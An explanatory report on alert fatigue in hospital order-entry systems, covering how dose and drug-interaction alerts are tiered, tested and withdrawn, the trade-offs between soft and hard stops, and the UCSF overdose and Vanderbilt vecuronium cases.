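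The software warned the physician about the dose, and she overrode the warning. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019). The pharmacist who checked the new order also overrode a warning. According to Wachter, the alert looked much like the one for a dose slightly over the limit, and nothing marked this as a 39-fold overdose. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* quotes later figures from Wachter of up to 30,000 alerts a month for UCSF's doctors and 160,000 for its pharmacists, which is more than 5,000 a day for the pharmacists.

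A robot then packed the tablets. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), a surgeon's blog post, argues that a pharmacist counting them out by hand would probably have questioned the order. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, found the dose strange. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, and then scanned the barcode, which confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he didn't object. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

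The robot and the barcode scan could not have caught the error because they only checked that the tablets matched the order, and the order was wrong. Only the dose alerts automatically compared the dose with a safe limit. Otherwise, a person had to notice the number of tablets, and the one who did was working on an unfamiliar ward.

Alert fatigue probably contributed, since the physician had learned to disregard alerts. But the hidden unit and the uniform warning box could have misled an attentive physician too. The hospital's investigation, as Skeptical Scalpel summarises it, listed alert fatigue along with an overly complex ordering program, a busy satellite pharmacy, a nurse working on an unfamiliar ward and a culture that may have discouraged questions. Fewer alerts might have helped the physician notice this one, but a better order form would have prevented the mistake.

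### Withdrawing low-value alerts

Most research on reducing alert fatigue measures what clinicians click, and much less measures patient outcomes. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, covers 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Eighteen examined ways to reduce fatigue, but only five of the 44 reported clinical outcomes. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average, and the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

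The most direct remedy is to remove alerts that rarely help. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen even if pharmacists paid no more attention to the remaining alerts. Suppose they override 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always override. They would then override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without responding to any of them differently. To show that attention improved, the study would need to compare responses to the retained alerts before and after the change.

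After Brigham and Women's Hospital changed its record system, a much smaller share of overrides of kidney alerts was inappropriate, because many of the new alerts were trivial. But if kidney alerts rose fivefold, as alerts did overall, the number of inappropriate overrides would have risen slightly. For every 100 kidney alerts in the old system, clinicians overrode 74, about 54 of them inappropriately. The new system would show 500, and clinicians would override 485, about 61 of them inappropriately. The extra alerts may not have caused any such increase, though, because the two systems also used different rules.

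### Ranking alerts by severity

Another approach is to keep the alerts but interrupt clinicians only for the serious ones. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One presented all interactions alike, while the other ranked them by severity and blocked the most dangerous combinations. Across about 71,000 alerts, prescribers complied with 29% at the hospital with ranking and 10% at the other.

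Compliance with alerts for the most severe interactions was 100% at one hospital and 34% at the other. The first hospital used hard stops, which prescribers can't override, so the 100% doesn't show whether they paid attention to the alerts. The moderately severe alerts are more informative because prescribers could override them at both hospitals. Compliance with those alerts was also higher at the first hospital, at 29% compared with 10%. However, the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the study didn't assess whether each alert was right for the patient.

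A newer tool uses colours for the same purpose. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, checks the clinician's notes at set points in the visit. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, so the results may not carry over to hospitals.

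The study covered 39,849 visits. In a sample that physicians reviewed, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ clearly between the groups. OpenAI, which makes the model, took part in the study. Because the comparison group had no tool, the study can't separate the effect of the colours from the effect of the advice.

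### Patient data, repeats and timing

An alert can also become more accurate by using more of the patient's record. For example, PSNet suggests that a warning about drugs that can damage the kidneys could appear only for patients whose test results put them at high risk. The vancomycin alert described earlier would have been more useful if its rule had recognised a first dose.

Machine learning can improve alerts further. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a set of case studies, describes MedAware, a commercial product at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It produced almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. The alerts were five times as relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes.

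If that last figure is a rate per alert, the total number of changed orders fell to about a twelfth of what it had been. Many of the lost changes may have been unnecessary, but some might have prevented harm, and we can't tell which from the ratios alone. At two Boston centres, the older software would not have produced 68.2% of the product's alerts. The two kinds of software therefore seem to find partly different problems, and a hospital that replaces one with the other could lose warnings it needs.

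Repeated alerts are easier to reduce. Nearly a third of the drug alerts in the New York study were repeats, and once clinicians had overridden a drug alert for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing repeats, although they did not test the effect. Silencing an alert is risky because the patient's condition may change in the meantime. In the Massachusetts simulation, muting the sepsis model for eight hours made its predictions worse. A safer rule for drug alerts would be to silence repeats until the dose, the other drugs or a relevant test result changes.

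The timing of an alert matters because clinicians open a record with a purpose in mind. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, a clinician explained why they paid little attention to an alert about resuscitation status when opening a chart: "I intend to view their chart with a very specific goal". The same clinician wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, which the hospital didn't have. Some participants said that useless alerts caused them no fatigue, because they had stopped relying on them. A survey that measured only annoyance would miss those clinicians, who may be the least likely to notice a correct alert.

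### Finding alerts that have gone wrong

A good alert can become a bad one when a drug list, policy or ward routine changes, so hospitals need to keep checking alerts after launch. Alert logs are the obvious place to start.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how a team at Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, searched its logs for the first half of 2023. The team left out drug interaction and allergy alerts. Of about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides. These are five of them:

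| Alert | Times shown | No action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines taken before admission not verified | 303,166 | 99% |
| Emergency department not on the treatment team | 169,922 | 97% |
| Nursing alert about suicidal thoughts | 141,431 | 98% |
| Early nursing screen for discharge | 120,552 | 86% |
| Incomplete documentation of blood products | 117,186 | 96% |

With the interruptions this concentrated, fixing a few alerts could remove a large share of them. But about half came from alerts with a regulatory or compliance purpose, which a hospital may find hard to drop even if they do little for patients. The override percentages also need checking before anyone removes an alert. A nurse who closes the alert about suicidal thoughts may complete the assessment ten minutes later, and the log would still show an override.

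The team looked for sudden changes as well as high totals. Override rates were steady for eight of the 11 alerts but rose sharply for the other three. One of these three warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Its override rate jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site. Technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic, so the team interviewed people at the site. Mayo had just ended its universal mask requirement. The alert had begun as a list for infection control staff, but someone had later changed it to interrupt nurses and other clinicians too. Bedside nurses, many of them new, thought the alert was someone else's job to handle. The team recommended showing it silently to infection control staff only, but did not report whether this worked.

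Mayo already asked the people who proposed a new alert to report on it within three months of launch. A single early report can't catch a problem that starts years later with a change in mask policy. The team concluded that every alert needs a continuing owner in the clinical department that uses it.

Ranking alerts by overrides also misses those that have stopped appearing. If a pharmacy changes a drug's code, a rule that looks for the old code stops triggering alerts, and clinicians are unlikely to complain about a warning they never see. A monitoring system should flag sudden drops in how often an alert appears, as well as sudden rises. Hospitals can also review their alerts by starting from prescribing errors. PSNet describes researchers who searched prescribing data for antibiotic overdoses and found that many had reached patients. They used the results to refine the alerts and remove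 some useless ones.

Clinicians who override an alert sometimes explain in the comment box what is wrong with it. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) examined 120 rules that had each attracted at least ten override comments. After reading a sample of the comments, they judged 62 of the rules broken. They then tried to find the broken rules automatically. Only 8 of the 20 rules with the most comments were broken, but when they ranked rules by how often the comments contained irritated words, 16 of the top 20 were. This method is cheap enough for a small hospital, but it depends on clinicians writing down their complaints.

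### Testing and withdrawing alerts

A hospital can test a new version of an alert by showing it to a random half of its physicians while the rest see the old one. Suppose each version appears 2,000 times, and physicians follow the old one 10% of the time and the new one 12%. If the responses were independent, the margin of error on the two-point difference would be about 1.9 points, so the improvement would barely be statistically significant.

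But one physician's responses tend to resemble each other. With *m* alerts per physician and a correlation of *ρ* between the same physician's responses, the margin of error grows by a factor of

√[1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*].

With 40 alerts per physician and a modest correlation of 0.05, the margin grows by a factor of about 1.7, to 3.3 points. The apparent improvement could easily be due to chance. The hospital would need data from more physicians, since more alerts to the same ones would help less.

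Getting clinicians to follow an alert more often is an improvement only when the alert is right, so someone still has to review a sample of cases. A hospital could also test a low-risk alert by hiding it for a random half of patients while the software keeps logging when it would have appeared. If physicians correct the same kinds of orders just as often without the alert, it probably has no effect.

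Deciding to withdraw an alert is easier if the hospital sets the conditions for withdrawal before launch. After launch, removing an alert feels riskier than keeping it. According to a 2016 commentary cited by PSNet, developers were reluctant to remove alerts because they feared liability if a patient was later harmed.

A hospital could decide whether to withdraw an alert by weighing the time it takes against the errors it helps correct. An alert that appears 5,000 times a year and takes ten seconds each time uses about 14 hours of clinicians' time. If it leads them to correct 25 wrong orders, that is 200 alerts per correction. A hospital might accept this for a potentially fatal interaction but not for a duplicate laxative, so a single override-rate cutoff of, say, 95% can't serve as the withdrawal rule for both.

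Predictive models need the same upkeep, because patients and treatments change after developers train them. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, a short article by Yesil (2026), summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use but doesn't name the review. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the software after launch. This doesn't establish that oversight vanishes at launch, as Yesil concludes, because some hospitals may have had arrangements that the studies didn't describe. Still, people thought these projects worth publishing, and oversight is probably no better at hospitals that publish nothing.

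## Soft stops and hard stops

A hospital that keeps an alert must choose how much effort an override should take. The options range from a line of text that clinicians can ignore to an outright refusal of the order. In a randomised trial at Philadelphia hospitals, making clinicians give a reason did not reduce risky prescribing. In another randomised trial at the same hospitals, a barrier that nearly forbade a dangerous drug combination made clinicians abandon far more of the orders, but four patients went without drugs they needed.

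### The range of resistance

Each step down this table makes an override harder. The times are rough estimates.

| Barrier | Time an override takes | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Passive notice | Almost none | Oversights, if the clinician happens to read it |
| One click | A few seconds | Slips that the clinician recognises at once |
| Reason chosen from a list | 5 to 10 seconds | The same slips, and orders that no listed reason fits |
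| Typed reason | 10 to 30 seconds | Orders that the clinician finds hard to justify in words |
| Second person's approval | Minutes to hours | Mistaken beliefs, if the second person knows better |
| Refusal | No override, so the clinician must find another treatment | Every order the rule covers, right or wrong |

Alerts that require at most a typed reason leave the decision with the clinician who placed the order. They work best against slips, such as picking the wrong drug from a menu. They are weaker against mistaken beliefs, because a physician who wrongly thinks a drug interaction is harmless can give a reason as easily as one who is right. A second person may recognize the mistake, though the pharmacist in the UCSF case also overrode the dose warning.

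Interrupting clinicians can have a much larger effect than showing them a passive notice. Colin Walsh and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center randomly assigned 596 encounters with neurology patients to a pop-up or a passive notice about suicide risk. Physician's Weekly's *Interruptive Clinical Decision Support Prompts More Suicide Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that clinicians decided to screen for suicide risk in 42% of encounters with the pop-up and 4% with the notice. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found randomised evidence only for interruptive alerts. Its studies of passive alerts all had positive results, but none was randomised.

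One interruption takes little time. In *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*, a study of outpatients with sinusitis, clinicians took a median of 7 seconds to acknowledge the alert. At that pace, its 3,037 appearances took about six hours in total. The share of patients who got the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% while the alert ran silently to 30% after it began to interrupt.

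Researchers define "hard stop" differently, which makes their results harder to compare. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reserve the term for alerts that a clinician can't get past alone. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses it for any alert that a prescriber must answer before continuing. Most clinicians can get past such an alert alone, so it is really a soft stop.

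### Asking for a reason

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking it with an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen makes serious bleeding more likely. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested whether clinicians would order the two drugs together less often if they had to respond to an alert. From August 2006 to December 2007, the trial randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to a commercial alert that needed no response or to a custom alert that asked for a reason for overriding it.

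Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the custom alerts (114 of 464) and 28% of the commercial ones (154 of 560). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the custom alert as with the commercial one (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). A large benefit from the custom alert is therefore unlikely, but a reduction of up to about 30% in the odds would still fit the data.

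The two alerts also differed less than "passive" suggests. The trial's registry entry, which Syfrah (2009) reproduces, describes the commercial alert as a message box, so both groups saw a warning, and the trial mostly tested the effect of requiring a reason. That may be why its result differs so much from that of the suicide-screening trial. It may also be easier to get clinicians to ask an extra question than to give up a drug they have already chosen.

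A required reason could still help if someone else uses it. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, studied the lists of reasons at ten US sites. Some reasons left the matter to another person, but other users often couldn't see the reasons. They found 177 different reasons in all, and each site offered between 3 and 100. Many sites listed reasons unrelated to drug interactions.

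Clinicians rarely type an explanation if they can avoid it. In the primary care study by Slight and colleagues, prescribers typed one for only 18 of 496 overrides. But clinicians' comments helped Aaron and colleagues find faults in 26% of the active rules in their system.

The reason a clinician selects for an override can also show that they have postponed a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, primary care clinicians overrode more than half of the alerts recommending blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease. They most often said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A reminder at the next visit would suit these cases better than a stricter stop.

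A hospital should ask clinicians why they are overriding an alert only if someone will read the answer, since otherwise the question wastes time. It should keep the list of reasons short, make typing optional and show the answer to the pharmacist or nurse who handles the order next.

### A near-hard stop on warfarin with an antibiotic

The same research group tested a much stricter barrier on orders for warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in Pablo Garcia's overdose (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*). The antibiotic makes bleeding from warfarin much more likely. Brian Strom called the combination "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university health system that ran the trial.

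The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new alert or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who prescribed both drugs. The alert blocked orders for both drugs at once, and orders for either drug if the patient was already on the other.

Clinicians had two ways past the alert. They could phone the pharmacist or enter in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, which threatens people with weak immune systems. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, report that clinicians used the pneumonia exemption for only seven alerts. The exemption wasn't in the alert's main text, which had instructions to call the pharmacy if the antibiotic was urgently needed and to stop the antibiotic before ordering warfarin.

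The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians in the near-hard-stop group responded this way to 57.2% of alerts (111 of 194), while those in the usual-practice group did so in 13.5% of the cases where the alert would have appeared (20 of 148). The odds of reordering were 88% lower in the near-hard-stop group, which Strom and Schinnar describe as being 88% less likely to reorder. The reorder rate itself was about half as high, at 42.8% compared with 86.5%. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

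Four patients in the near-hard-stop group had problems with their treatment:

- One waited three days for the antibiotic.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic to prevent an infection.
- One waited one day for warfarin.
- One waited three days for warfarin.

These patients needed the drugs despite the interaction. A patient who takes warfarin long term can develop a dangerous clot if treatment lapses, and an infection can get worse while a patient waits for an antibiotic. For some people with HIV, the benefit of the antibiotic can justify giving both drugs and watching closely for bleeding. In the four patients' records, the researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

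The hospital's ethics board nevertheless stopped the trial in February 2007, less than a month before its planned end. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* quotes Strom as saying that the board was originally so sure the alert would work that it worried withholding it from the control group might be unethical.

Of the 52 patients in the near-hard-stop group whom the alerts concerned, about one in 13 had a delay or missed treatment. We don't know how many bleeds the alert prevented. The 10-minute measure can't be used to work this out, because a clinician who gave up on a needed drug counted as a success. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

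### Other comparisons of soft and hard stops

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops, but only four compared them directly with soft stops. Hard stops did better in three. The fourth tested reminders to renew orders for physical restraints, and TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports that it found no difference in renewal time or in the number of restraint orders. Another of the four found that a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests saved more money than a soft one. None compared how often patients were injured, so the review supports hard stops as a way to change orders but provides little evidence on whether they make patients safer.

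Clinicians sometimes work around hard stops. Ten of the reviewed studies reported on users' experience, and three of those found poor acceptance that led to workarounds, according to TechTarget. In one, clinicians had to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, so they stopped using the template, and documentation did not improve. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the limit that triggered the stop. Entering false data can do more damage than an override, because other clinicians may later rely on the data.

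More recent comparisons mostly involve tests for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that can cause severe diarrhoea. Some people carry it harmlessly, and if one of them has diarrhoea from laxatives, a sensitive test may detect the bacteria and lead to unnecessary antibiotics. US hospitals must also report positive tests and can lose money if their rates are high, which gives them another reason to limit testing.

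*Head-to-Head Comparison of "Soft Stop" and "Hard Stop" alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 652-bed academic hospital that tried a soft stop and then a hard stop. The soft stop advised against testing patients on laxatives, and for six months a physician contacted everyone who ignored it. The hospital's standardised infection rate did not change with the soft stop, but it fell after the hard stop blocked these tests. Other changes over the three years may have contributed to the fall. Because a hospital can't count infections it doesn't test for, the fall could mean fewer needless diagnoses, more missed infections or both.

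Doughman, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a hard stop for C. difficile testing*, checked what happened to patients after a refusal. The University of North Carolina's hospital began to require an infection specialist's approval for tests outside the guidelines after an earlier alert had no effect. Over about six months, specialists reviewed 53 of 85 such orders and refused 20. None of the 20 patients later received antibiotics for *C. difficile*, and the one who later needed a test had a negative result. This is reassuring, but if one refusal in ten caused harm, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no harm in 20 refusals.

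Wang, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Three stages of laboratory stewardship in improving appropriate Clostridioides difficile testing*, studied a weaker barrier and then a stronger one at two community hospitals in Michigan. At first, clinicians had to confirm that the patient had at least three loose stools in 24 hours without laxatives. Wang and colleagues call this a hard stop, although clinicians could pass it without anyone else's approval. They estimate that it cut testing by 28%, but testing then rose by about 6% a month, which suggests that the effect faded. Later, the hospitals required an infection specialist's approval for tests ordered more than three days after admission, and the estimated testing rate fell by another 42%. Reported infections also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount at that stage.

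Together, these studies suggest that requiring another person's approval changes more orders than a reminder or a self-declaration does. They do not show how often these changes help the patient, which depends on how many of the stopped orders were wrong.

### When a hard stop is worth having

Suppose an alert stops an order. Let *p* be the probability that the order is wrong, which is the alert's positive predictive value. *H* is the harm done by a wrong order that goes through, and *D* is the harm done by delaying a right one. The stop blocks a share *b* of wrong orders and delays a share *d* of right orders. The expected harm per stopped order is

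*p* × *H* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*) × *D* × *d*.

The first part is the harm from wrong orders that get through, and the second is the harm from delays. A hard stop usually has a higher *b* and a higher *d* than a soft one. Comparing the total for each shows that the hard stop does less harm when

*p* × *H* × (*b*_hard − *b*_soft) > (1 − *p*) × *D* × (*d*_hard − *d*_soft).

The left side is the harm the hard stop prevents by blocking more wrong orders, and the right side is the harm it adds by delaying more correct ones.

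Take an invented alert that is right 10% of the time, so *p* = 0.1, and suppose a wrong order does 10 units of harm. The hard stop blocks 60% of wrong orders and the soft stop blocks 15%. The hard stop delays 30% of right orders and the soft stop delays 2%. The left side is 0.1 × 10 × 0.45 = 0.45, and the right side is 0.9 × *D* × 0.28 = 0.252 × *D*. Here is the result for 1,000 stopped orders:

| | Hard stop | Soft stop |
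|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders that go through, out of 100 | 40 | 85 |
| Right orders delayed, out of 900 | 270 | 18 |
| Total harm if *D* = 1 | 670 | 868 |
| Total harm if *D* = 2 | 940 | 886 |

The hard stop is better if a delay does 1 unit of harm, but the soft stop is better once the harm exceeds about 1.8 units. A hospital would rarely know the harm of a delay that precisely, so it should be reluctant to choose a hard stop for an alert like this.

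A more accurate alert makes it easier to choose between a soft stop and a hard stop. In North Carolina, the specialists refused 20 of the 53 orders they reviewed, or 38%. If *p* were 0.38 in the example, the hard stop would be better until *D* was almost as large as the harm of a wrong order, which is 10. It therefore makes sense to improve the rule before making it stricter.

The pump's hard limit in the vancomycin example is easy to justify. Hardly any infusion above it would be correct, and the nurse could fix her entry in seconds, so the delay did almost no harm. Blocking warfarin is much harder to justify, because some patients need both drugs and a wrongly blocked order can stay blocked for days.

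*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study, proposes that an alert should interrupt more when the danger is more critical. Ranking alerts by severity follows the same principle, but severity covers only *H*. A hard stop can be a poor choice even for a very dangerous interaction if most of the orders it would block are right and urgent.

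The formula leaves out clinicians' time and the harm from workarounds, both of which usually count against a hard stop. It also treats *b* and *d* as fixed, although the effect of the Philadelphia alert faded within months.

### Emergency exemptions and approvers

Any delay can be dangerous for a few patients, and the average harm of a delay can hide this. Suppose that 45 of the 900 right orders in the example are urgent and that delaying one does 30 units of harm, while delaying any of the other 855 does half a unit. The average is just under 2, so the soft stop is better. If the hospital exempts the urgent orders, the hard stop adds only about 120 units of harm through delays and prevents 450 by blocking wrong orders. This assumes that no wrong orders get through the exemption.

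An exemption has to be easy to find. The Philadelphia alert had one for preventing pneumonia, but a critically ill patient still missed preventive treatment with the antibiotic. If that treatment was for the kind of pneumonia the exemption covered, a clinician could have bypassed the alert without help. An exemption should appear in the alert's main text and, in urgent cases, work without a phone call. Clinicians may claim urgency for convenience, so someone should review a sample of urgent orders afterwards.

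For orders that can wait a little, the speed of the approver matters most. If a consistently quick approver cut the share of right orders delayed from 30% to 10%, the hard stop in the example would be better until *D* reached 6.25, instead of 1.8.

Hospitals have handled this in different ways. The two Michigan hospitals kept an infection specialist on call day and night, although they had only three between them. UMass Memorial Medical Center ran its hard stop on *C. difficile* tests only from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, or 50 of the 168 hours in a week. The alert linked to a chat where clinicians could ask for approval. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) describe this system in an abstract indexed under an unrelated title, *Influenza Positivity in Acute Myocardial Infarction Compared With Other Emergency Department Diagnoses*.

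In the first year or so, the UMass alert appeared 432 times for 214 patients, and clinicians carried out 79 tests, 20 of them positive. Reviewers attributed 17 of 88 hospital-onset cases to inappropriate testing in the year before the alert and 4 of 58 in the year after. Switching the stop off at night avoids leaving a patient without an approver, but it also lets a clinician order the test without approval by waiting until five o'clock. That may be acceptable for a stool test, but it would make little sense for a dangerous drug combination, which is just as dangerous at night.

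Clinicians may also go around the approver. In North Carolina, 38% of the orders outside the guidelines had no approval from the designated specialists. A senior physician emailed 18 of the clinicians responsible. Some of them needed better instructions, and others had been right about the patient. Three hadn't known about the requirement, and two said their patients had refused the laxatives, though nobody had recorded the refusals. The share who avoided the process fell from 53% in the first month to 33% in the sixth.

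A hospital should therefore measure how long approvals take, especially at night, and decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. It could release the order after a set time and alert a pharmacist to check it. Antibiotic approvals raise the same problem, because an infection can get worse during the wait.

### Offering a safer alternative

An alert that only warns against an order leaves the clinician to work out what to do instead. One that offers a suitable replacement can prevent wrong orders without delaying right ones. In the example, if offering a replacement let the soft stop prevent 40% of wrong orders instead of 15%, the harm when *D* = 1 would be 618 units with the soft stop and 670 with the hard stop, so the soft stop would be better even when delays did little harm.

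Some evidence suggests that alternatives influence physicians' choices. Medical Economics' *'Choice overload' may not apply to physicians, new study suggests* (2025) describes a study in which Northwestern University researchers gave 402 US primary care physicians a set of common clinical scenarios. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025) reports that physicians who saw two or more alternatives chose a better option 62% of the time, compared with 44% for those who saw only one. Physicians may respond differently with real patients, who have their own preferences and may already have tried the alternative.

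An alert can also preselect the safer choice. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes an alert for patients who inherited a reduced ability to break down certain painkillers. By default, it removes the risky painkiller and offers naproxen as a suitable replacement. *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* describes a similar alert for a blood sugar test that reflects average levels over several months. If the patient had the test within the last 30 days, the alert shows the result and removes the new order unless the clinician chooses to keep it. In both designs, following the advice takes less effort than overriding it, but the clinician can override it without permission.

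Accepting a default doesn't always change treatment. In the study of blood pressure alerts, clinicians who accepted the pre-selected order signed it only about a third of the time. A hospital that counted acceptances would overestimate the effect, so it should count signed orders or, better, the drugs that patients receive.

When no single alternative suits most patients, the alert can offer advice from a person. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use*, a trial protocol, describes an alert that appears when a prescription for a newer blood thinner doesn't follow the guidelines. The prescriber can click a button to ask a specialist pharmacist to review the case and recommend changes, but doesn't need approval to proceed.

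## Emergency overrides at dispensing cabinets and infusion pumps

The Philadelphia warfarin alert was so hard to override that four patients' necessary treatment was delayed or missed. A drug cabinet can fail in the opposite way, because its emergency override lets nurses bypass the pharmacist's check. Nurses who use it for routine care lose that check without saving time that matters. In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville used an override to withdraw the wrong drug, and her patient died.

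### How a cabinet override works

The cabinet's screen shows the patient's profile, which lists the drugs a pharmacist has verified for that patient. An override opens a longer list that the hospital chose in advance, and the nurse can take any drug on it immediately. A patient who stops breathing after too much morphine, for example, needs the antidote within minutes and can't wait for a pharmacist to verify it.

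Skipping the pharmacist's review can let an unsafe drug reach the patient. In one Pennsylvania case, a pharmacist noticed that a patient was allergic to morphine and contacted the physician, but the nurse had already taken the drug by override and given it. The patient had no serious reaction.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has long required a pharmacist to review an order before a nurse takes the drug from a cabinet. It allows exceptions when the delay would harm the patient and when a physician controls the whole process from order to injection. Vanderbilt's policy included the first exception and gave a sudden change in the patient's condition as an example.

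The exception covers the pharmacist's review, not the order itself. In its guidance for hospitals, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024), a US nonprofit that collects reports of drug errors, says that a true override begins with a protocol or an order, which can be spoken. It ends with a decision not to wait for the pharmacist.

### The death at Vanderbilt

Charlene Murphey, 75, entered the hospital on 24 December with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was improving and waiting for a bed on an ordinary ward. Staff took her to radiology for a PET scan, but she was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her. A physician ordered Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. Federal inspectors found in 2018 that the order was entered at 2:47 p.m. and a pharmacist verified it at 2:49.

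The radiology nurses declined to give the drug because the patient would need monitoring. Murphey's own nurse was covering for a colleague, so the job passed to RaDonda Vaught, who was helping wherever the unit needed her and training a new nurse. Vaught told the inspectors that she looked for Versed in Murphey's profile, didn't find it and switched to the override list. While talking to the trainee, she typed "VE" and picked the first drug on the screen, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

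The override saved no time, because the sedative had been available in the profile for ten minutes. The cabinet searched by generic name, so Vaught needed to search for midazolam.

A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders. Vecuronium comes as a powder and Versed as a liquid, but Vaught read only the mixing directions on the back of the vial and missed the name on the front and the words "paralyzing agent" on the cap. The hospital had not yet introduced barcode scanning in radiology, so no scanner checked the vial against the order.

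Vaught gave the injection and left. Technicians could see Murphey on a camera, but the picture was too poor to show whether she was breathing. A transporter found her unresponsive, and staff called an emergency team at 3:29, half an hour after Vaught had taken the vial. The team restarted her heart, but she had severe brain damage and died early the next morning.

Another nurse noticed the vial that afternoon, and Vaught told the medical team at once what she had done. Vanderbilt was legally required to report the error to regulators but did not, and it told the medical examiner's office that the death was natural, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. An anonymous tip brought inspectors months later. The federal government then threatened to end the hospital's Medicare agreement, according to Becker's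 Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. The government accepted a corrective plan in November 2018.

### Routine overrides during a system change

Vanderbilt had switched to a new electronic health record in November 2017. Vaught's lawyer argued that the record, the cabinets and the pharmacy were not exchanging data promptly, which caused long delays. Vaught said that the hospital told nurses to use overrides to get around the delays, and that Murphey's care alone required at least 20 overrides in three days (Becker's Hospital Review, *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides*).

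Other nurses partly supported her account. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution, testified that all the nurses had delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get around them. Advisory Board (2022) reports similar testimony from Leanna Craft, a nurse educator in the unit. But Terry Bosen, the hospital's medication safety officer, testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before the death. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread.

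This testimony helps explain why Vaught treated an override as normal. It doesn't show that a delay caused this override, since the pharmacist had already verified the order. The habit may still have contributed, because a nurse who often finds ordered drugs missing from the profile has less reason to suspect that she searched for the wrong name.

### The prosecution and its critics

Prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019 with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. The override was central to the homicide charge. A spokesman for the district attorney argued that overriding safeguards met the definition of "reckless", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Safeguards overridden in Vanderbilt nurse's medication error*. Daily Nurse describes the broader argument that she ignored a series of warnings.

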